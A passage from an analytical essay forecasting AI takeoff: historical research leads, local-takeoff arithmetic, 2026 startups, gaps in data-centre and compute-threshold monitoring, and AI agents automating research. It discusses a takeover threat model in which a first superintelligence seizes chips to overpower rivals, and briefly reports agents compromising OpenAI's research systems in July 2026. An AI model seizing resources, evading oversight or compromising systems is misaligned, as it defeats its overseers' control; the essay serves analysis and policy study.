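AlexNet also had public forerunners. Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland were already training convolutional networks on GPUs, and in August 2011, 14 months before AlexNet's win, they won a contest in recognising German traffic signs. Their program made fewer errors than the human volunteers. But the contest had only 43 kinds of sign, and a sceptic could reasonably doubt that the method would work on ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

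Outsiders had even clearer warning of GPT-2. OpenAI published GPT-1 eight months earlier and said that more compute and data should improve it. Google's BERT, another transformer pre-trained on unlabelled text, beat GPT-1 on standard language tests in October 2018. Anyone following the field could see that larger versions were likely. It was much harder to predict that a larger model would attempt translation or answer questions without training for those tasks.

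### How long rivals took to catch up

A leader's public advantage is the time between its demonstration and a rival's comparable one.

| Leader | Rival | Public lead |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | Tencent's Fine Art, March 2017 | 12 months |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | Facebook's ELF OpenGo, May 2018 | 6 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | DeepMind's Gopher, December 2021 | 18 months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

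The Go figures are probably too low. Fine Art won a computer tournament in Tokyo and beat a 7-dan professional in one exhibition game, a weaker result than AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol. The commenter on *June 2012* estimated that Zen reached the level of the best humans about two years after AlphaGo. ELF OpenGo was clearly superhuman, since it won all 14 of its games against four leading professionals, but those games don't establish whether it was as strong as AlphaGo Zero.

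The figure for GPT-3 is misleading in the other direction. DeepMind finished training Gopher seven months after GPT-3's publication but did not announce it for another 11 months, so an outsider would have thought OpenAI's lead was more than twice as long as it was.

How long OpenAI led with o1 depends on which version you count from. DeepSeek-R1 was released four months after o1-preview, but it matched the full o1, which had been out for six weeks.

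A rival that matches an old system may still be behind the latest one. By the time Fine Art won its tournament, DeepMind had AlphaGo Master, which was far stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol.

### Why the length of the lead matters

If rivals are close behind, many organisations should have powerful AI at about the same time. If they are far behind, one project could become much more powerful than all the others, which is called a local takeoff. How much a lead matters depends on the length of the takeoff. If a takeoff lasts T months and a rival starts L months late but moves at the same speed, the rival will have completed (T − L) / T of the takeoff when the leader finishes.

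| Length of takeoff | Rival 4 months behind | Rival 18 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 97% complete | 85% complete |
| 2 years | 83% complete | 25% complete |
| 3 months | Not started | Not started |

A four-month lead like OpenAI's with o1-preview would hardly matter in a ten-year takeoff, but it would be decisive in a three-month one. Even in a two-year takeoff, the rival could be much weaker than 83 percent suggests. If an AI system's output doubled every month, a system four months ahead would produce 16 times as much. The table also assumes that the rival knows what to build, so a developer that kept its method secret could have a longer lead unless others discovered it independently.

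Byrnes expects a local takeoff even though he thinks the new method would be easy to copy. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that the first such AI to seize extra chips could use them to seize more. He also thinks a few intermediate stages would not change the outcome. In his view, even if AI systems of ordinary human ability had been in use for five years, a later superintelligence could still outbid or overpower them all. One reader objected that people who had lived with moderately capable hacking systems would have built better defences by then.

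A leader could use its advantage to slow down and test its system. Byrnes thinks this would require a large lead and excellent secrecy, and that it would realistically add months rather than years.

### Would anyone release an early version?

An early product would give outsiders some warning, but Byrnes expects the new paradigm to reach superintelligence before its developers deploy it. Two years before superintelligence, or even much closer to it, the systems would still be no help with serious intellectual work, so few people would want them. The developers would need so little computing power that they would feel little pressure to earn revenue. Their engineers could make obvious improvements to the model instead of spending that time preparing a product. Safety or ethical concerns, or the time needed to study the system, might delay deployment further. Byrnes allows that companies might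 profitably use an early version in robotics.

Greenblatt expects more warning, arguing in his comment on *Foom & Doom 1* that developers would first have a weaker version of the new method and could combine it with language models. The combination might then improve along existing trends, perhaps faster than before. He expects a takeoff of roughly six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade.

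Byrnes doubts there would be anything useful to combine. He thinks the cortex's learning algorithm is the essential part, and that the brain's other methods, such as learning from rewards, are either irrelevant to language models or already familiar to their developers.

Past methods often started as additions to older ones. Attention improved recurrent networks before the transformer replaced them, and AlphaGo added neural networks to existing tree search. Both examples support Greenblatt's view, since the new component was useful before anyone had the full design.

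Early commercial use of a method did not always lead outsiders to expect much more from it. Banks used convolutional networks to read cheques for years before most researchers working on photographs took the networks seriously. A robot maker could likewise sell products based on the next paradigm without many people realising what else the paradigm could do.

### The small laboratories of 2026

Several new companies are looking for alternatives to today's language models. Many are well funded and have famous founders, so outsiders know who they are but have little evidence of how well their methods work.

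Ineffable Intelligence, a London company led by David Silver of the AlphaGo team, wants to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reported that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation. By September, it had named six more people as cofounders. Four of them came from Google DeepMind, and three of those four had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II.

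Ineffable has a small staff but access to a lot of computing power. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) describes the company's plan to build "superlearners" on the newest Nvidia chips that Google rents out. If Ineffable spent half of its $1.1 billion renting H100s at $2 an hour and ran them at 40 percent of their peak speed, it could do about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 19 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

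Safe Superintelligence (SSI) was founded by Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and was later OpenAI's chief scientist. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, noted that the company had no product in July 2026 but expected to have ten times as much compute within a year. Nvidia invested $5 billion and got to see the company's research, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026). As with the Fan Hui match, a few insiders had evidence that the public lacked. The size of the investment suggests that Nvidia was impressed, but Nvidia also sells the chips the company will use. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that the company might soon launch a language model, so its method may turn out to be a variation on existing models.

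Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build systems that keep learning from their own experience. Ordinary neural networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls it "totally curable".

Pathway and a two-person project have published results. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* describes Pathway's BDH-CQ, which reasons with lists of numbers instead of words. In a paper dated 10 August 2026, Pathway's researchers tested it on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which a program must work out a rule from a few examples. They estimate that one of OpenAI's leading models can be up to 11 times more expensive to run than BDH-CQ.

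The other result, which is easier to check, comes from *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026). The paper presents AlexNot, a program without a neural network that searches for short rules to explain each puzzle. It solved 13.33 percent of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the test, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle. Case and Danger estimate a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle, so 240 puzzles would cost less than one cent.

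Case and Danger compare this score with the top three in the 2025 contest, but those entries had to solve secret puzzles, while anyone can study the public ones. Their better evidence is from the contest's own leaderboard, where AlexNot combined with the previous year's winning neural network scored 31.53 percent. Leading language models solve far more of these puzzles, at much greater cost. Case and Danger do not think the field should abandon neural networks, and their best result came from combining one with their new method, as Greenblatt would expect.

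| Developer | People named | Money raised | Evidence reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | Silver and six cofounders | $1.1 billion | No test scores |
| Safe Superintelligence | Sutskever | $7 billion, according to Globes | Research shown privately to Nvidia |
| Oak Lab | Sutton and Javed | Not reported | No test scores |
| Pathway | Not reported | Not reported | Company's own test and cost estimate |
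| AlexNot | Case and Danger | Not reported | Public code and a contest score |

Ineffable and Safe Superintelligence partly support Byrnes's expectation that developers could postpone selling anything, since investors have given billions of dollars to a company without a product. But both laboratories are buying large amounts of computing power, so neither resembles the small group with a few chips that he describes.

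### What a watch on data centres would miss

A regulator that monitored only large data centres would probably notice Ineffable and Safe Superintelligence, but it would learn how many chips they used, not whether their methods worked. It would miss AlexNot, and it would probably have missed the original AlphaGo, which was trained on 50 GPUs. The thousands of chips behind AlphaGo Zero would have been much easier to spot, but by then DeepMind had already beaten the best human players.

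Rules based on training compute have a similar gap. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-3 used about a thirtieth of that, and AlphaZero about a two-hundredth. The human-level system that Byrnes imagines would use at most about a five-hundredth. Much stricter limits would still leave room for many new ideas, as Barnett found in a study of compute caps.

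Testing finished models would help, but Byrnes points out that a system that keeps learning might fail a test and later work out how to pass it. A regulator would have to repeat the tests for as long as the system was in use.

Regulators may get the earliest warning from published research. Byrnes thinks much of the work towards the next paradigm consists of small experiments that researchers post online. A regulator could read those papers without inspecting any chips, but would have to recognise the important ones among thousands of others. If Greenblatt is right that the first powerful version will need a very large cluster, monitoring data centres would still give some warning before a superintelligence could run on cheap hardware.

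## What changes when AI systems do much of the research?

People did almost all the research in the historical cases, so those maturation times reflect how fast people can read, write code and check results. By late 2026 AI agents were doing a large part of that work at the leading laboratories. If they also help with the next paradigm, it could mature faster than past ones. The speedup would depend on how much of the work still needs people or has to wait for experiments.

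### How much research AI agents do

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives newer success rates. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's research and development its model Claude leads. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated how much faster Anthropic's models are improving.

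| Source | What it measures | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delegated tasks of 2 to 4 human hours, completed unaided | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| OpenAI | Delegated tasks of 4 to 8 human hours, completed | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |
| Anthropic | Research and development work led by Claude | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| METR | Speed of improvement in Anthropic's benchmark scores | 1 (March 2024 to October 2025) | 1.9 (since October 2025) |

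OpenAI's percentages cover only the tasks researchers chose to delegate, not all research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, and that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the rise. Success also varied by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

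Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The company weights tasks by how long they would take people and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

METR measured results rather than activity. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the speed-up in model improvement, and reports METR's guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the work between the transformer and GPT-3 had gone 1.9 times as fast, it would have taken about 18 months instead of 35. But METR's figure covers well-specified tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public cannot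 fully check the figure.

New ideas are harder to count than completed tasks. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI researchers discussed ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra with interviewers and said that people had supplied those ideas. They said the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights about pre-training for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, but they still criticised the agents' research judgement.

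In theoretical computer science, an AI model has supplied the main ideas behind a major result. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song had solved a decades-old problem about finding the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. Their algorithm takes time proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices. They wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra, and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them. Other researchers can check such an algorithm by reading the proof, but they usually have to train a model to find out whether a new way of training AI works.

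### Ten people and three years

Suppose a project needs 30 person-years of work, which takes ten people three years. AI then makes nine-tenths of the work ten times as fast and leaves the other tenth unchanged. The project now takes

36 × (0.1 + 0.9 / 10) = 6.8 months

More than half of that time, 3.6 months, is spent on the tenth of the work that AI did not speed up. Even infinitely fast AI could not get the total below 3.6 months, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human review became the constraint at Anthropic when Claude began writing most of the company's code. Mathematicians also have to check AI-written results. The day after OpenAI released its large collection of them in October, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

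The limit is less strict if extra work on the automated tasks can partly make up for less work on the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the most that a team of L people can achieve with unlimited computing power as

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where α is the share of tasks that AI can do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one kind of work can replace another, and the formula applies when σ is between 0 and 1. With nine-tenths of tasks automated and σ close to 0, ten people can do the work of 100, as in Amdahl's law. With σ at 0.5, they can do the work of 1,000. A forecast can therefore change tenfold because of a number that nobody has measured well.

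Now suppose the project also needs 12 months of experiments that nobody can speed up, such as 26 two-week training runs, each based on the result of the previous one. Without AI, the whole project takes four years.

| What AI speeds up | Labour | Experiments | Total | Share spent on experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 months | 12 months | 48 months | 25% |
| Nine-tenths of the labour, 10 times | 6.8 months | 12 months | 18.8 months | 64% |
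| Nine-tenths of the labour, 100 times | 3.9 months | 12 months | 15.9 months | 75% |
| All the labour, 10 times | 3.6 months | 12 months | 15.6 months | 77% |
| All the labour, 100 times | 0.4 months | 12 months | 12.4 months | 97% |

Making the labour 100 times as fast makes the project less than four times as fast, because the experiments, which initially take a quarter of the project's time, come to take nearly all of it.

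People inside and outside the laboratories disagree about how strong this effect is. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean roughly 40-fold faster labour, rejects that figure, and guesses that fivefold would be enough. By the table's arithmetic, doubling the pace requires fivefold faster labour if experiments originally take 37.5 percent of the time, and 40-fold if they take 49 percent. A fairly small difference in the assumed share of time spent waiting for experiments can therefore produce an eightfold difference in the labour speedup required.

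Safety problems can also cause delays. In July 2026, after agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August it restricted work on Astra to more secure systems, and the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week. Work on other models used about 85 percent of the freed computing power, so the restriction delayed Astra much more than it reduced the overall amount of experimentation.

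### Can more labour replace experiments?

The 12 months in the example are fixed by assumption. In practice, a larger or cleverer workforce might choose experiments better, learn more from small ones, or run several at once. Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it cannot.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure which description fits AI research. In their model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at the rate

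dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

K is the computing power used for research, L is labour (human or AI), and F combines them into effective research effort. The exponent φ is higher if good algorithms make further improvements easier to find. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel. θ is a constant.

The combination F depends on σ, which here measures how easily labour can replace computing power. Suppose the two inputs have equal weight, the number of chips stays fixed, and AI increases labour 100-fold. If σ is 0.5, effective effort rises 1.98-fold, and no amount of labour can more than double it. If σ is 2, effective effort rises 30-fold.

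Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024, as computing power became much cheaper relative to staff. Their first estimate was 2.58, which means that a 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of computing leads a company to use about 2.58 percent more computing per employee. At that value, labour and computing power are strong substitutes.

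Their second estimate allowed for the growing size of the leading models. An experiment on a small model may reveal little about a much larger one, so they counted how many experiments near the size of the leading models a company could afford. If computing becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training runs become a hundred times bigger, each full-size experiment costs ten times as much. Companies kept spending a growing share of their money on computing even as these experiments became more expensive relative to staff, which suggests that they could not do without the experiments. The estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

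Neither estimate is firm. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. They also assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments, and they acknowledged that it could badly distort the second estimate. The first estimate uses better data, but if its model were right, adjusting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer.

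The chips that run AI researchers are a further constraint. Cunningham and colleagues treat them as a separate input from the chips that run experiments, and a shortage of either could slow research.

A paradigm like the one Byrnes expects would loosen the limit on experiments. If a full training run needed only ten H100s, a company with 10,000 could do 1,000 full-size runs at once. If one run depended on the result of another, its researchers would still have to wait two weeks for that result.

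### Could progress in software feed on itself?

Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who can then improve the algorithms further. Whitfill and Wu worked out that, on a fixed stock of chips, this loop speeds up without limit when φ + λ > 1, provided labour can easily replace computing power (σ above 1). Suppose AI does all the research and the first doubling of algorithm quality takes six months. If φ + λ is 1.5, the next two doublings take 4.2 and 3 months. If it is 0.5, they take 8.5 and 12 months, so progress slows down even though the AI workforce keeps growing.

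If labour and computing power are complements (σ below 1), the condition is φ > 1. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because progress would then speed up without limit even with a constant number of human researchers.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought estimated how fast and how far AI would progress once it had fully automated AI research. Their answer depends on the initial speed-up, how quickly further improvements become harder to find, and how far algorithms can improve before they reach a limit. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would produce more than ten years of progress in that time.

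These figures are judgements about inputs that researchers have barely measured, and they start from full automation, which no laboratory has reached. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described signs that it might soon. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

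### Are language models still ordinary research tools?

Language models now do research work that search engines and programming libraries do not, so Byrnes's 2025 comparison of them to those tools no longer fits. OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of the two-to-four-hour jobs researchers give them. GPT-6.2 Astra supplied the main ideas for a new algorithm, and Claude helped Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis. Researchers who use these agents also value them highly. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 percent of their team in exchange for three months of access to leading agents.

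It is still unclear whether Byrnes's broader view of language models is correct. At OpenAI, people set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and as of August high-level planning was only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. Most of the measured work involves improving language models, where the agents can draw on years of papers and code. The agents may be less useful for a method unlike anything in their training data.

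If Byrnes was wrong about the tools, his forecast should be shorter. He allowed at most two years for fifteen people to do 30 person-years of work. If nine-tenths of that work went ten times faster, the team would finish it in 4.6 months. Ten consecutive two-week training runs would add 4.6 months, for a total of about nine. A small company could also afford the tools. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October. At that rate, fifteen people working 250 days a year would spend $9 million a year.

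However, large companies have the same tools, more chips to run them on, and models they have not released. They could assign agents to neglected ideas that their staff have no time for, so a small group would be less likely to have the new paradigm to itself for long.

Person-years will also become a poor measure of effort. In October the average OpenAI researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day. If those hours counted as labour, fifteen researchers would log 30 person-years in under four months. But agent hours include failed attempts and work that nobody uses, so they would not show how much research the team had done.
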